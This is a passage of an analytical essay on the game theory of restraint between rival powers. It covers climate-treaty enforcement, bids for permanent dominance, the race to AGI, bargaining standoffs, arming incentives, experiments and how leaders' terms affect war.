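A country loses little by leaving in this model because the other members only adjust to its departure. A harsher punishment would work only if the other members preferred carrying it out to forgiving the violator. Barrett (1999) examined this condition in *A Theory of Full International Cooperation*. Suppose contributing to a public good costs a country 1 and returns 0.4 to every country. If one of three members violates the agreement, the other two can stop contributing for a year while the violator contributes alone. They then get 0.4 each, more than the 0.2 they get when all three contribute, so they have no reason to forgive. With four members, full cooperation gives each country 0.6, so the punishers would rather call the punishment off. Large agreements of this kind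 can therefore be sustained only if each member gains little from them. Ten countries could sustain one if the return were only 0.11, for example, but each would then gain just 0.1 a year.

Camilla Bretteville Froyn and Jon Hovi showed in *A Climate Agreement with Full Participation* (2008) that this limit depends on everyone joining in the punishment. Suppose 100 countries pay for the same good, each gaining 39 a year, and only two stop paying for a year after a violation. Those two get 39.2 each that year, so they would object to skipping the punishment. The violator gains 0.6 and loses 0.8 the following year, so a δ of 0.75 is enough to deter it. But the other 97 countries also lose 0.8 each during the punishment, so the plan works only if two objectors can stop the rest from forgiving the violator.

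Another remedy is to punish countries by some means other than withholding the good itself. In *Climate Clubs* (2015), William Nordhaus modelled 15 regions and found that climate agreements without penalties achieved almost nothing, while modest tariffs on outsiders could sustain a large coalition that cut emissions substantially. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, restricted trade in those chemicals with countries outside the treaty. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined. Barrett attributed much of this success to the trade restrictions, though substitutes for the chemicals also turned out to be cheap, so countries had little temptation to keep using the old ones.

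## What if one violation could win everything for good?

In all the violations considered so far, the violator got T for a while and the other powers were still there to punish it afterwards. A country that went on using ozone-damaging chemicals, for example, would have gained a little each year until its trading partners responded. Patience favours restraint in such cases because the punishment outlasts the gain. But a power that seized everything beyond Earth, or built a weapon that disarmed its rival, might keep what it had won for ever. Patience makes a power care more about losing the benefits of restraint, but also more about winning a prize that lasts.

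### A bid for everything

Suppose that two powers each hold half of a resource, and that the whole is worth 1 point a year. Either power can make a bid for all of it, which succeeds with probability q. The fighting destroys 10% of the resource, and the loser ends up with nothing. A power that keeps the peace gets 0.5 a year for ever, while a power that bids has a chance q of getting 0.9 a year for ever. At a yearly discount rate r, a point a year for ever is worth 1/r today, so the bid pays if

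0.9q/r > 0.5/r.

The discount rate cancels out, so the bid is worth making whenever q exceeds 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, whether the power discounts at 5% a year or at 0.1%.

This assumes that twice as much of the resource is worth twice as much to its owner. For most purposes, people value the second half less than the first. If value rises with the square root of resources, half is worth 71% as much as the whole. The bid is then worthwhile only if q√0.9 exceeds √0.5, so q must be above about 0.75. If half were worth 99% as much as the nine-tenths a winner would keep, q would have to exceed 0.99.

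How a power would use the resources can therefore matter more than its patience. A government that wants its citizens to live well may soon have enough. According to Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), impartial moral goals may come closer to the linear case. For example, a power that wants as many happy lives as possible could put the last star to as much use as the first. Two such powers with different ideas of happiness would be more tempted to gamble than two that only wanted to be comfortable.

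### When patience creates the temptation

The discount rate cancels out of the comparison between winning and keeping the peace only if the benefits of both start immediately and last equally long. Often a power has to commit resources to a bid for victory long before it gains anything from it.

Suppose a power can give up 1 point now to send an expedition that returns 0.02 points a year for ever, starting in 20 years. At an annual discount rate of r, those returns are worth 0.02e^(−20r)/r today. At 5% this is about 0.15, so the power would not send the expedition even if nobody objected. At 0.1% it is about 19.6, nearly twenty times what the power gives up. The expedition becomes worthwhile once the discount rate falls below about 1.5%. A patient power would therefore give up a large gain by agreeing not to send it, while an impatient one would give up nothing.

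The same is true of a bid that needs expensive preparation. Suppose a bid for the whole resource costs 5 points in advance, which is ten years of a power's peacetime income. A power with linear values that discounts at 5% then needs an 83% chance of success. If it discounts at 0.1%, it needs only 56%, because the cost of preparation is tiny compared with the value of the prize.

Fear of the rival has a stronger effect. Suppose a power thinks that each year there is a 1% chance that its rival will make a successful bid and leave it with nothing. Peace is then worth 0.5/(r + 0.01), but victory is still worth 0.9/r because it would remove the danger. If preparation uses no resources, the bid is now worth making when q is above 0.46 if r is 5% a year, and when q is above 0.05 if r is 0.1%. A very patient power would take a one-in-twenty chance of lasting safety because it expects the peace to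 end in its defeat within about a century. Dangers that victory would not remove, such as an asteroid strike, do not have this effect because they shorten both futures equally.

### When nobody is left to punish

Game theorists study such problems with stochastic games, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. In a stochastic game, the players' actions can change the situation, or "state", that they face next. An absorbing state is one the players can never leave, such as one power's complete and permanent victory.

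The standard folk theorems assume that after any violation the players return to the same game, with the same means of hurting one another. In *A Folk Theorem for Stochastic Games* (1995), Prajit Dutta extended the result to games with changing states. His theorem requires, among other things, that the payoffs players can reach in the long run, and the worst payoff the others can force on each of them, not depend on the starting state. A decisive victory breaks this condition because the two powers could previously divide the resource in many ways, but now the winner has 0.9 and the loser has nothing, whatever either does.

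Harsher punishments made restraint easier in ordinary repeated games, but they do not help here because a successful bidder never faces them. Each power can secure an average of 0.9q by bidding, so it will reject any agreement that gives it less. If the power that strikes first wins with probability q = 0.6, each needs at least 0.54 a year to hold back. That is 1.08 in total, and they have only 1 point a year to share, so no agreement between powers with linear values can satisfy both.

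Unequal strength causes less trouble than an advantage from striking first. Suppose A would win 70% of the time whoever started the fight. Because fighting destroys 10% of the resource, A could expect 63% of it from a war and B 27%, so a split of 65 to 35 satisfies both. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon showed that a peaceful division becomes impossible once the advantage of striking first exceeds the combined cost of fighting. The first example meets this condition because a power wins 60% of the time if it strikes first and 40% if its rival does, and that 20-point difference is larger than the 10% lost to fighting.

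The loser's ability to retaliate can also keep the peace. If a defeated power could still destroy 45% of what the winner had captured, a successful bid would bring slightly less than 0.5 a year, so even certain victory would not be worthwhile. Missiles on submarines are useful because they would let a power retaliate after a first strike.

### Stakes that grow or fluctuate

Some changes of state are not final. If all the payoffs grow at the same rate, restraint becomes easier because the future payoffs a violator would lose are larger than the present ones. If payoffs grow by 3% a year, a power that discounts at 5% weighs the future as though it discounted at 2%. When T is 21, the longest response lag that still deters it rises from 2.1 years to 5.3. If payoffs shrink by 3% a year instead, the limit falls to 1.3 years.

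Fluctuating stakes are more dangerous. In *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms* (1986), Julio Rotemberg and Garth Saloner modeled a cartel whose members know how strong demand is before they set their prices. A boom increases the sales a firm can gain at once by undercutting the others, but not the punishment, which comes later, when demand is likely to be closer to normal.

The two powers would have this problem if, say, all the payoffs in the original table were 50 times larger in one year out of a hundred, and nobody could predict when such a year would come. Violating gains 2 points in an ordinary year and 100 in an exceptional one. A power that violates loses an average of about 3 points in each later year because restraint has ended. Those losses are worth 58 points today at a discount rate of 5% and nearly 3,000 at 0.1%, so only the more patient power would hold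 back in an exceptional year. If the payoffs were 50 times larger every year, both powers would hold back, because the later losses would grow as much as the gain from violating.

Rotemberg and Saloner modelled a cartel that lowers its agreed price during booms, so that a cheat has less to gain. They found support for this in the American car industry of the 1950s, in cement prices, and in the 1880s railways whose price wars Green and Porter had explained by weak demand. Powers could similarly allow each other a limited amount of taking in exceptional years, which would preserve the agreement for ordinary ones.

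This remedy doesn't work if the exceptional year brings a decisive advantage, because there may be no ordinary years afterwards. If both powers knew when a decisive technology would arrive, restraint could unravel backwards from that date, as it did from the last year of the 100-year agreement. If they don't know the date, the outcome depends on how likely the technology is to arrive in any given year.

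### A race that ends when somebody wins

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) modelled this case for RAND in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. In their model, two countries each choose between a careful pace and a faster one that neglects safety. One of them is bound to reach AGI first and collect the larger prize. If either rushes, both suffer a loss, c, which represents risks such as losing control of the AI, its use to make new weapons, or war between the great powers.

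In the simplest version, the countries choose once whether to rush. If both go at the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. Suppose a country that rushes alone has an 80% chance, and coming first is worth 80 points more than coming second. Rushing alone then gains a country 0.3 × 80, or 24 points, minus c, the loss both countries bear if either rushes. If c is 10, each does better by rushing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither did. If c is 30, a country has no reason to rush while its rival is careful, but it still has a reason to rush if its rival does, because it will bear the loss either way. A high enough c therefore turns the prisoner's dilemma into a game in which each country will be careful if it trusts the other to be.

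Abraham and colleagues then let the countries choose again every round until AGI arrives, collecting smaller benefits from ordinary AI in the meantime. Let h be the chance that AGI arrives in any one round and G the 24-point gain from rushing alone. If the interim benefits follow the original payoff table, with a careful pace as restraint and rushing as taking, their condition for restraint under grim trigger becomes

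**c + (R − P)(1 − h)/h > hG + (1 − h)(T − P).**

The left side contains the shared cost restraint avoids and the interim benefits it preserves, while the right side contains the better chance of winning this round and the interim benefit of rushing alone. When h is 1, the condition reduces to c > G, the single-choice result. As h approaches 0, the interim benefits outweigh everything else, and restraint holds no matter how large the prize is. With c at 10 and one round a year, restraint holds as long as the yearly chance of AGI is below about 43%.

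The model keeps h fixed, but Abraham and colleagues note that h may rise as knowledge accumulates. Restraint that was easy when AGI seemed remote could then fail as AGI came closer, and a power that expected this failure would have less reason to preserve restraint now.

A second RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), is less encouraging about repetition. It starts with a game in which the United States and China each choose once. Cooperation would bring the most growth, but both sides sabotage each other. Repeated play makes the competition worse, as do decisive "wonder weapons" and the option of a pre-emptive strike. Cooperation becomes possible only when Root adds shared risks that build up over time. Dangers that a winner cannot escape are therefore important in both models.

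### Do rewards and costs grow together?

An online exchange about Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model of growth and human extinction dealt with how patience affects such a race. In the model, society as a whole chooses how much to spend on safety and how much on consumption. Carl Shulman, a researcher on long-term risks, objected that this assumes away nearly all of the problem, because a society that chose collectively would never spend anything on bombing itself and so would own no nuclear weapons.

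A defender of the model replied that people neglect safety mainly because they care too little about the distant future. The United States might be willing to pay ten times as much to reduce the risk of extinction if it valued foreigners as much as its own citizens, and many orders of magnitude more if it valued future people as much as living ones.

Shulman thought this was backwards, because longtermism, the view that the far future matters greatly, raises both the rewards and the costs in a prisoner's dilemma. It makes disaster look worse, but it also makes the chance to decide which religion or political system will prevail for the rest of history more attractive. When the United States alone had nuclear weapons, some scientists favoured a preventive war because they feared permanent totalitarian rule. Shulman added that protecting people already alive is reason enough to spend heavily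 on safety, so effective bargaining between today's powers would secure almost all of the benefit.

The defender accepted that patience has roughly symmetrical effects on arms races, but worried more about climate change and commercial carelessness. Shulman answered that a rational world regulator would not accept even a 1% chance of destroying society for a small profit. If so, the remaining problem is conflict between states.

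The RAND condition can show when the two effects balance. In the next table, coming first is worth 80 points more than coming second to a power that discounts at 5%, and rushing costs 10. The rows differ in which of these effects last for ever. (The calculation ignores discounting before AGI arrives.)

| Value of coming first | Shared cost of rushing | Highest yearly chance of AGI at which restraint holds, at 5% | The same, at 0.1% |
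|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points a year for ever | 10 points once | 43% | 4% |
| 4 points a year for ever | 0.5 points a year for ever | 43% | 42% |
| 80 points once | 0.5 points a year for ever | 43% | any |

The middle row shows Shulman's symmetry, where both the prize and the harm are permanent and a fiftyfold difference in discount rates hardly matters. In the top row, the harm is temporary but the prize is permanent, and patience makes restraint much harder. In the bottom row, the prize is temporary but the harm is permanent, so a very patient power has no reason to rush while its rival holds back. Extinction would be permanent, and most technological leads in the past have been temporary, which favours the bottom row. However, the current race is driven by the fear that a lead in AGI would be permanent.

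### Sharing the prize before anyone has won it

A homeowner can insure a house before lightning strikes it but not afterwards. Forethought applies the same reasoning to rival powers. While neither knows which will win, both may prefer a guaranteed share to a gamble.

In its example, the United States and China each have an even chance of gaining a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to take control of nearly everything. The winner would get 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. Both sides care about the order of magnitude of what they get, so going from 100 units to 1,000 is worth as much to them as going from 1,000 to 10,000. The gamble is therefore worth only as much to each side as a guaranteed 100 units, while an equal split would give each 5,000. Guaranteeing both sides 100 units would leave 9,800 to bargain over.

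The surplus shrinks as one side pulls ahead, because the leader demands more to give up its chance of winning. The table gives the surplus as a share of all resources, using Forethought's figures for the order-of-magnitude case and the same calculation for square-root values.

| Leader's chance of winning | Surplus, order-of-magnitude values | Surplus, square-root values |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98% | 49% |
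| 90% | 60% | 18% |
| 95% | 37% | 9% |
| 99% | 9% | 2% |

Forethought concludes that both sides should settle as early as possible. If the odds are even today and news next year will move them to 90% for one side, the surplus will fall from 98% to 60% whichever side the news favours. Waiting also shrinks the surplus on average when one side is already ahead, because more is lost if the odds become more unequal than is gained if they become less so. The leader may still want to hold out for better terms, but the other side can offer it a larger share to settle now, and both will do better than by waiting.

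The argument for haste no longer holds if the powers value resources linearly. Uncertainty itself then doesn't make them worse off, so a deal saves only what fighting would destroy. If that is 10% of the resources, the deal saves 10% whatever each power's odds of winning.

Forethought also sees a moral reason for sharing, since a future with several value systems leaves room for comparison and trade between them. But an early deal would settle who owns what before the powers had done much of the thinking a long reflection is for. Forethought accepts this as the main objection to such deals and suggests limits, such as capping how much of the future anyone can commit, or deciding only who owns resources and not how they are used.

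### Would the winner honour the deal?

An early agreement has to hold even after one side learns that it is about to win. If fighting caused no losses, a power with order-of-magnitude values that had agreed to an equal split would do better to break the agreement once its chance of winning passed about 92%. The threshold would be about 70% with square-root values and 50% with linear values. A reader of Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* raised this objection, pointing out that stronger parties have often broken earlier deals. Insurance works because a court can make the insurer pay, but no court could make a dominant power hand over half the stars.

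Forethought concedes that a power which expects to win everything by defecting has a strong reason to do so, and that sanctions and a bad reputation would not deter it. Its main remedy is to keep such an opportunity from arising. The two powers would grow in proportion, watch each other closely, and respond to small violations before these added up to a winning lead.

Splitting one large temptation into many small ones lets patience support restraint again. Suppose a violation gains a power 0.02 points a year permanently, starting at once, but the power also loses 0.05 points a year permanently once its rival responds and restraint breaks down. Violating is unprofitable if the rival takes less than 18 years to respond, for a power that discounts at 5% a year, or less than 916 years for one that discounts at 0.1%. These limits assume that the violator cannot use the delay to build a decisive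 lead.

Keeping both powers vulnerable is one way to prevent such a lead. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defences so that neither country could hope to strike the other and escape retaliation. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues have proposed a similar arrangement for AI, called "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which each power could disable a rival's project if it threatened to become dominant. Forethought also considers enforcement by AI systems, including a jointly built force that would hold both powers to the deal.

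A more modest option is to agree for a limited period, such as 20 years, and then negotiate again. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed for a review after 30 years, which may have made it easier for governments to sign when nobody knew what the continent was worth. But a power that is ahead at the time of the review will demand better terms, so the agreement provides much less insurance against falling behind. Both powers may also race for a strong position as the date approaches, and the first agreement could break down before it expires.

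Forethought is unsure whether any of these arrangements would work, though more hopeful than not. Its greatest doubt about balanced growth is that one power might build the decisive technology in secret. The other power would then miss the small violations it was supposed to punish, and would learn of the large one only when it could no longer respond.

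## Can longer horizons make agreement harder?

Before two powers can keep an agreement, they have to settle its terms. Many possible agreements would suit both better than unrestrained competition, but the two will rank them differently. Fearon (1998) argued in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* that nearly every attempt at cooperation between states begins with this problem, whether it concerns tariffs, missiles or pollution. Patience makes an agreement easier to enforce but can make it harder to reach, because a power that cares about the distant future has more to gain by holding out for better terms.

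### Holding out for better terms

Fearon's model has two phases. In the first, two states choose between two deals, one favouring each state. Neither benefits from cooperation until one gives in. In the second, they play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which the chosen deal sets the payoffs for mutual restraint and grim trigger enforces the deal.

Suppose one deal gives A 3.5 points a year and B 2.5, and the other reverses these figures. Until one side concedes, both take, and each gets 1 point a year. The payoff from violating either deal stays at 5.

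Bargaining in the first phase is worthwhile only if the powers can enforce the resulting deal in the second. The power with the worse deal gets 2.5 a year for complying, so restraint requires a δ of at least (5 − 2.5)/(5 − 1), or 0.625. With a one-year response lag, this means discounting at no more than 47% a year. Less patient powers would expect either deal to collapse, so they might talk for show but would have no reason to bargain seriously. More patient powers could enforce either deal, so they would have a reason to bargain over which one to adopt.

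Winning the standoff brings 1 extra point a year forever, which is worth 1/r today. While they wait, each power loses 1.5 points a year, the difference between the worse deal and no deal. In the equilibrium with the longest delays, neither power knows when the other will give in, and each is indifferent between conceding now and waiting a little longer. This requires the rival's rate of conceding, multiplied by the prize of 1/r, to equal the yearly loss of 1.5 points. Each power therefore concedes at a rate of 1.5r a year, and the average wait until one of them does is 1/(3r) years.

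| Yearly discount rate | Are the deals enforceable? | Average wait for agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | No | No serious talks |
| 20% | Yes | 1.7 years |
| 5% | Yes | 6.7 years |
| 0.1% | Yes | 333 years |

Measured at their own discount rates, the most patient powers lose no more from the standoff than the others do. At any of the three lowest rates, each power expects the equivalent of 2.5 points a year for ever, the same as if it conceded at once, because the delay cancels out the rest of the gain from agreement. But powers that discount at 0.1% would keep taking resources for three centuries before they agreed to stop, which would be a disaster for anyone who wanted those resources left alone.

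Fearon also considered states that know how much they lose by going without an agreement but not how much their rival loses. A state that loses little holds out longer, and by waiting it convinces its rival that its losses are low. In his example, a state whose losses are halfway along the possible range would hold out for about 8 years if it discounted at 5%, and for about 405 years at 0.1%.

The same game has other equilibria in which one side concedes at once, so long standoffs are not inevitable. Even in the slowest equilibrium, agreement can come quickly if both sides lose a lot without it. In Fearon's example, where winning is worth only 20% more than conceding and leaders discount future payoffs at 10% a year, they have a 63% chance of agreeing within a year.

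The restriction to two deals also matters. When bargainers can propose any split and know how much each loses by waiting, they agree immediately in standard models, however patient they are. When they have private information, the delay disappears in some equilibria as they lose less by waiting, but grows without limit in others. Fearon therefore claims only that patience can prolong a standoff.

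### Trade rounds and the arms race

Fearon found standoffs of this kind in negotiations under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the forerunner of the World Trade Organization. In the Kennedy Round, governments made the decisive concessions only in May 1967, just before the American president's authority to conclude a deal ran out. Two rounds later, in the Uruguay Round, the United States and the European Community each waited for the other to back down over farm subsidies. They let one American deadline pass in 1990 and another in 1993. Fearon argues that they held out because both expected the new rules to bind them for a long time, which made the exact terms worth fighting over.

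Fearon's main case is the early Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union both expected to face each other for decades, so the usual theory predicts that they would limit a costly arms race early. They failed to do so partly because Moscow refused to admit inspectors and satellites could not yet replace them. But Fearon thought disagreement over the terms of a deal mattered more. In a memo of June 1955, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles wrote that the Soviet bloc could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up this bargaining power for little in return. Dulles was willing to pay for an arms race because he expected the Soviet bloc to reach its limit first.

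The political scientist Matthew Evangelista had read the same period differently. He concluded that most American officials preferred an unlimited arms race to any agreement they could imagine reaching with Moscow, a situation Oye called Deadlock. Fearon replied that Dulles and President Eisenhower saw the race as costly and hoped to end it later on better terms. The two readings are hard to tell apart because a government holding out for better terms and one that wants no deal both reject the offers they receive. The talks that produced the 1972 arms agreements fit Fearon's account better. By then satellites had largely solved the monitoring problem, but the two sides still argued at length over which missiles to count and how many each could keep.

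This evidence is suggestive but not strong, and Fearon called his assessment preliminary. Governments negotiate seriously only when they think they could enforce the result. Records of negotiations will therefore make haggling look like the main obstacle, even if fear of cheating has prevented many other talks from starting. Talks also drag on because the issues are complicated or because leaders need time to win support at home.

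Fearon also had no measure of how patient the leaders were, so he used how long the parties expected an agreement to last as a rough substitute. Border disputes and civil wars, where a settlement may hold for generations, often drag on, while central banks quickly agree on joint action to steady a currency. But borders also matter more to governments than a few weeks of currency trading, so larger stakes could produce the same pattern even if patience had no effect.

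In a 2009 study of when states decide to bargain, David Bearce, Katharine Floros and Heather McKibben tried to measure the shadow of the future across many countries. According to Tingley's *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011), they assumed that the shadow was longer for two states that belonged to more of the same international organisations, had faster economic growth and had no election soon. Tingley welcomed the attempt but doubted that these measures isolate the shadow of the future from other influences. For example, countries that share many memberships may get on better.

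### Arming for a better position tomorrow

Patience can also encourage powers to arm. In *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?* (1996), Skaperdas and Syropoulos modelled rivals in a continuing conflict and found that they waste more resources when they value the future more. They also waste more when they start with more resources, when those resources could grow faster and when conflict is more effective.

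A two-year example shows why. Suppose two powers each have 10 units to spend. Whatever they don't spend on weapons goes into a common pool, which they divide in proportion to their weapons. If only this year counted, each would spend 5 units on weapons. Now suppose this year's weapons also decide how they divide another 10 units next year. Each then spends 5 + 2.5δ units on weapons, which is 6.25 at a δ of 0.5 and about 7.4 at 0.95. Since both arm more, they still split everything equally, and neither gains from the extra weapons. If next year's prize grew to 20 units, each would spend about 9.75 at a δ of 0.95 and leave almost nothing for the pool.

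*Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information* (Garfinkel and Skaperdas, 2000) applied this reasoning to open war. If doing better than an opponent today means doing better again tomorrow, the rewards of winning compound, and a side that accepts a peaceful division gives up the chance of a lasting advantage. War can then break out even when both sides understand the situation perfectly.

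*Conflict, Settlement, and the Shadow of the Future* (McBride and Skaperdas, 2009) gives a simple example in which two rivals compete for a prize of 100 points in each period. As long as both survive, each must spend 30 points a period on arms, so an equal split leaves each with 20. If they fight instead, the fighting destroys 30 points of the first period's prize, and each has an even chance of winning. The winner then takes the full 100 in every later period without needing arms, while the loser gets nothing.

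In the first period, fighting is worth an average of only 5 points to each side (half of 70, minus 30). In every later period it is worth an average of 50, compared with 20 under the settlement. Let p be the chance that the game continues after each period:

| Chance of another period | Value of settling | Value of fighting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 55 |
| 0.75 | 80 | 155 |

Fighting becomes the better choice once p exceeds 1/3. If p represents only discounting and a period lasts a year, fighting is better for every power that discounts at less than about 110% a year, so making such a power more patient would not change its choice. Patience would matter if arms cost each power only half a point a year. Fighting would then be better only for powers that discount at less than about 3.3%, so a power that discounted at 5% would settle, while one that discounted at 0.1% would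 fight.

This result depends partly on the assumption that the damage from fighting happens once, whereas the cost of an armed peace recurs every year. If fighting permanently destroyed more than 60% of the prize, it would never be worthwhile, because the survivors' average would fall below the 20 points each gets from settling. Powell notes in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict* that when fighting destroys only part of one period's benefits, the relative loss shrinks towards zero as the players become more patient. In his own model, fighting also destroys a share of all future benefits.

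The other assumption is that the rivals cannot agree to disarm. If neither needed arms, peace would bring each 50 points a period and fighting would gain them nothing. McBride and Skaperdas accept that threats of retaliation might sustain disarmament in some settings. But if such an equilibrium exists, the violent one probably exists too, and they think rivals are more likely to end up in the violent one because its strategies are simpler. They also note that very few states in history have been completely disarmed. Inspections that made disarmament safe would therefore remove a reason for war that otherwise grows stronger with patience.

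### Two experiments

McBride and Skaperdas tested their model with students at the University of California, Los Angeles, in three sessions. The students faced the payoffs described above, but their options had neutral names: "split" the points or "flip" for them. Each student made one choice with each of a series of partners, after learning whether the chance of another round was 0, 0.5 or 0.75. One session raised this chance in steps, another lowered it, and the third did both.

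In all three sessions, the students chose to flip significantly more often when the chance of another round was 0.5 or 0.75 than when it was 0. Raising the chance from 0.5 to 0.75 made a significant difference in only one session. This fits the model, in which any chance above 1/3 favours fighting.

Tingley tested a different reason for fighting, which Fearon had described in 1995. If a power expects its rival to grow stronger, it may prefer to fight now, because the rival cannot commit to being generous later. In Tingley's experiment, one student offered another a share of a new prize each round. If the second student refused, both paid a fifth of a prize, and a lottery gave one of them the whole prize for that round and all later rounds. The second student had a 70% chance of winning it in the first round but only 30% from then on.

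With a 70% chance of another round, refusing in the first round is worth about 2.13 prizes to the second student. Accepting the entire first prize and then bargaining from a weaker position is worth only 1.56, so the student should refuse any offer. With a 30% chance of another round, refusing is worth 0.8 prizes, and the student should accept any offer above about 73% of the prize.

Tingley assigned 36 students to each of these conditions, and they played through every partner twice. The first time, they refused 54% of first-round offers when another round was likely and 55% when it was unlikely. The second time, they refused 63% and 51%, a gap that could still be due to chance. Among offers of at least 70% of the prize, however, they refused 61% when another round was likely and 35% when it was unlikely, a large and statistically clear gap.

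Experience therefore brought the students' behaviour closer to the theory, but it remained far from the prediction that they would refuse every first-round offer in one condition and reach agreement in the other. Both experiments also built the long-term advantage of fighting into the payoffs, so they cannot show how often real rivals have such an advantage, though they are good evidence that people notice it when it exists. Because no student could delay an agreement to get better terms, neither experiment tested Fearon's war of attrition.

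### What shortens a standoff

Powers reach agreement sooner when delay is worse for them, but a yearly penalty has a limited effect on very patient powers. If each power in the bargaining example got −2 a year without an agreement instead of 1, the average wait at a discount rate of 0.1% would fall from 333 years to 111, which is still very long.

The risk of losing the agreement works much better. Suppose the talks have a 1% chance each year of collapsing for good, after which both powers take in every later year. A power that discounts at 0.1% values the agreement so highly that this small risk makes it concede eleven times as readily. Talks between two such powers now last 23 years on average and have a 23% chance of collapsing, compared with 5% for powers that discount at 5%, so patience remains a handicap.

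When more than two states are negotiating, one that holds out also risks the others going ahead without it, a threat that isn't available between only two powers. When Britain resisted terms for a single European market in the 1980s, France and Germany threatened to form a free-trade area between themselves.

An obvious division can prevent a standoff. The economist Thomas Schelling called this a focal point, an outcome that each side expects the other to expect. If both powers see an equal split as the natural answer, each starts getting 3 points a year immediately, and neither has reason to expect more from waiting. However, they may disagree about what counts as equal. Equal shares per power would favour the one with fewer people, while equal shares per person would favour the one with more. Fearon suggests that international institutions help here, because repeated bargaining under the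 same rules creates precedents.

Side payments narrow the gap between winning and losing the standoff. If the winner had to compensate the loser so that the winner got 3.1 points a year and the loser 2.9, the average wait would fall from 6.7 years to about one at a discount rate of 5%, and from 333 years to 53 at 0.1%. The powers would still have to agree on the compensation, and they could haggle over that too.

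Side payments can also prevent the kind of war that Tingley studied. In that game, the rising player needed to offer about 1.57 prizes in the first round but had only one to give. If it could have borrowed the rest against its later gains, both players would have done better than by fighting. Powell mentions loans and foreign aid as ways to make such an offer possible.

A 20-year limit on each deal would also help. At a discount rate of 0.1%, the prize for holding out would fall from 1,000 points to about 20, and the average wait from 333 years to 6.6. But if restraint lapsed while the powers negotiated each new deal, they would spend about a quarter of the time without restraint. They could keep the old terms in force until they agree on new ones, but then the power that the old terms favour would have no reason to hurry.

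## Do long-lasting leaders and regimes cooperate more?

The models so far give each power a single discount rate, as though one person ruled it forever. But leaders decide whether a state keeps its agreements, and most of them leave office long before the state disappears. Some expect to rule for decades, while others know the month they must leave. Comparing their behaviour is the closest available test of whether patience produces restraint between states.

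### Leaders who expect to leave

Suppose a leader cares only about what happens while in office and must leave after exactly five years. Retaliation for a violation in the fifth year would come too late to affect that leader, so the leader has no reason to hold back. Rivals expect this, so restraint also fails in the fourth year, and so on back to the first, as it did in the 100-year agreement. If the leader doesn't know the departure date, the yearly risk of losing office only raises the effective discount rate. Restraint can then survive, but the sooner the leader expects to leave, the faster rivals must be able to respond to violations.

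The prediction is much weaker if the decision belongs to a group whose members leave at different times. Suppose a five-member council governs A by majority vote. Each member serves five years, and one seat changes hands every year. Ignoring discounting, a member with n years left gets 3n points if restraint lasts and 5 + (n − 1) if A violates now, so anyone with at least three years left prefers restraint. Three of the five members always have that long left, so the council can keep an agreement forever, although a single leader serving the same five years could not.

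A party that hopes to win the next election, or a civil service whose officials expect thirty-year careers, could keep a departing president cooperating in the same way if it had the power to overrule the president. But a successor may feel no duty to keep a predecessor's promises, in which case the relationship ends when the leader leaves, however durable the state is.

Conconi and Sahuguet showed in *Policymakers' Horizon and the Sustainability of International Cooperation* that leaders with limited but renewable terms can sustain cooperation more easily than leaders who live forever, because re-election disciplines them. In an earlier paper, *Re-election Incentives and the Sustainability of International Cooperation*, they considered terms that end at different times in different countries and found that fully efficient cooperation lasts only if leaders can stand for re-election.

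This discipline can fail if voters mainly remember the months before an election. B's leader might let A take something shortly before A's election, and A's leader might return the favour before B's. These deals would get both leaders re-elected but undermine steady restraint between their countries. Term limits could then improve cooperation by removing the motive for such deals.

### Term limits and war

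Conconi, Sahuguet and Zanardi (2017), in *Electoral Incentives, Term Limits, and the Sustainability of Peace*, applied this reasoning to war. In their model, a country that attacks a peaceful neighbour gains a fraction G of the neighbour's wealth and spends a fraction K of its own on fighting. If two equally wealthy countries attack each other, neither gains anything and both still pay K. Leaders count only a share α of that cost, since other people do most of the suffering. With these payoffs, the grim-trigger threshold for a leader whom nobody can dismiss is

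**δ ≥ 1 − αK/G.**

If G is 30% and K is 20%, citizens who count the whole cost would keep the peace at a δ of 0.33, while a leader who counts half of it would need a δ of 0.67.

Suppose that voters always re-elect a leader who keeps the peace and always dismiss one who attacks. If a term in office is worth a fraction Z of the country's wealth to the leader, the threshold becomes (G − αK)/(G + Z). When a term is worth as much as the spoils of a successful attack (Z = G), the threshold is 0.33, and the prospect of an election makes the leader as careful as the voters.

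A leader in a final term again needs a δ of 0.67, and so does an autocrat. The autocrat in this model rules for ever but is harder to keep at peace than a leader seeking re-election, because the autocrat keeps the benefits of office in peace or war. Long tenure therefore adds restraint only to the extent that staying in office depends on keeping the peace. Since one tempted leader is enough to start a war, a democracy and an autocracy are as likely to fight in this model as two autocracies.

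*Democratic peace and electoral accountability* (Conconi, Sahuguet and Zanardi, 2014) combined a new dataset on term limits in 177 countries from 1816 to 2001 with records of conflicts between states. Two democracies whose leaders could both run again were less likely to fight each other than two autocracies or a mixed pair. If a binding term limit barred at least one leader from running again, the two democracies were as prone to conflict as the other pairs. Under two-term limits, conflict was more likely in the second term than in the first. This comparison between terms is more convincing because the country and its constitution stay largely the same.

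Zeigler and colleagues studied disputes involving 48 democracies with term limits between 1976 and 2000. They also found that leaders who could not run again were more likely to start disputes. Kurt Taylor Gaubatz found in 1991 that democracies tend to start conflicts early in the electoral cycle, when the next election is furthest away.

Final-term leaders may also get into more conflicts because rivals expect little of them and push harder. Haynes found in 2012 that presidents who cannot run again do worse in crisis bargaining than those who can.

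### Punishing a leader instead of a country

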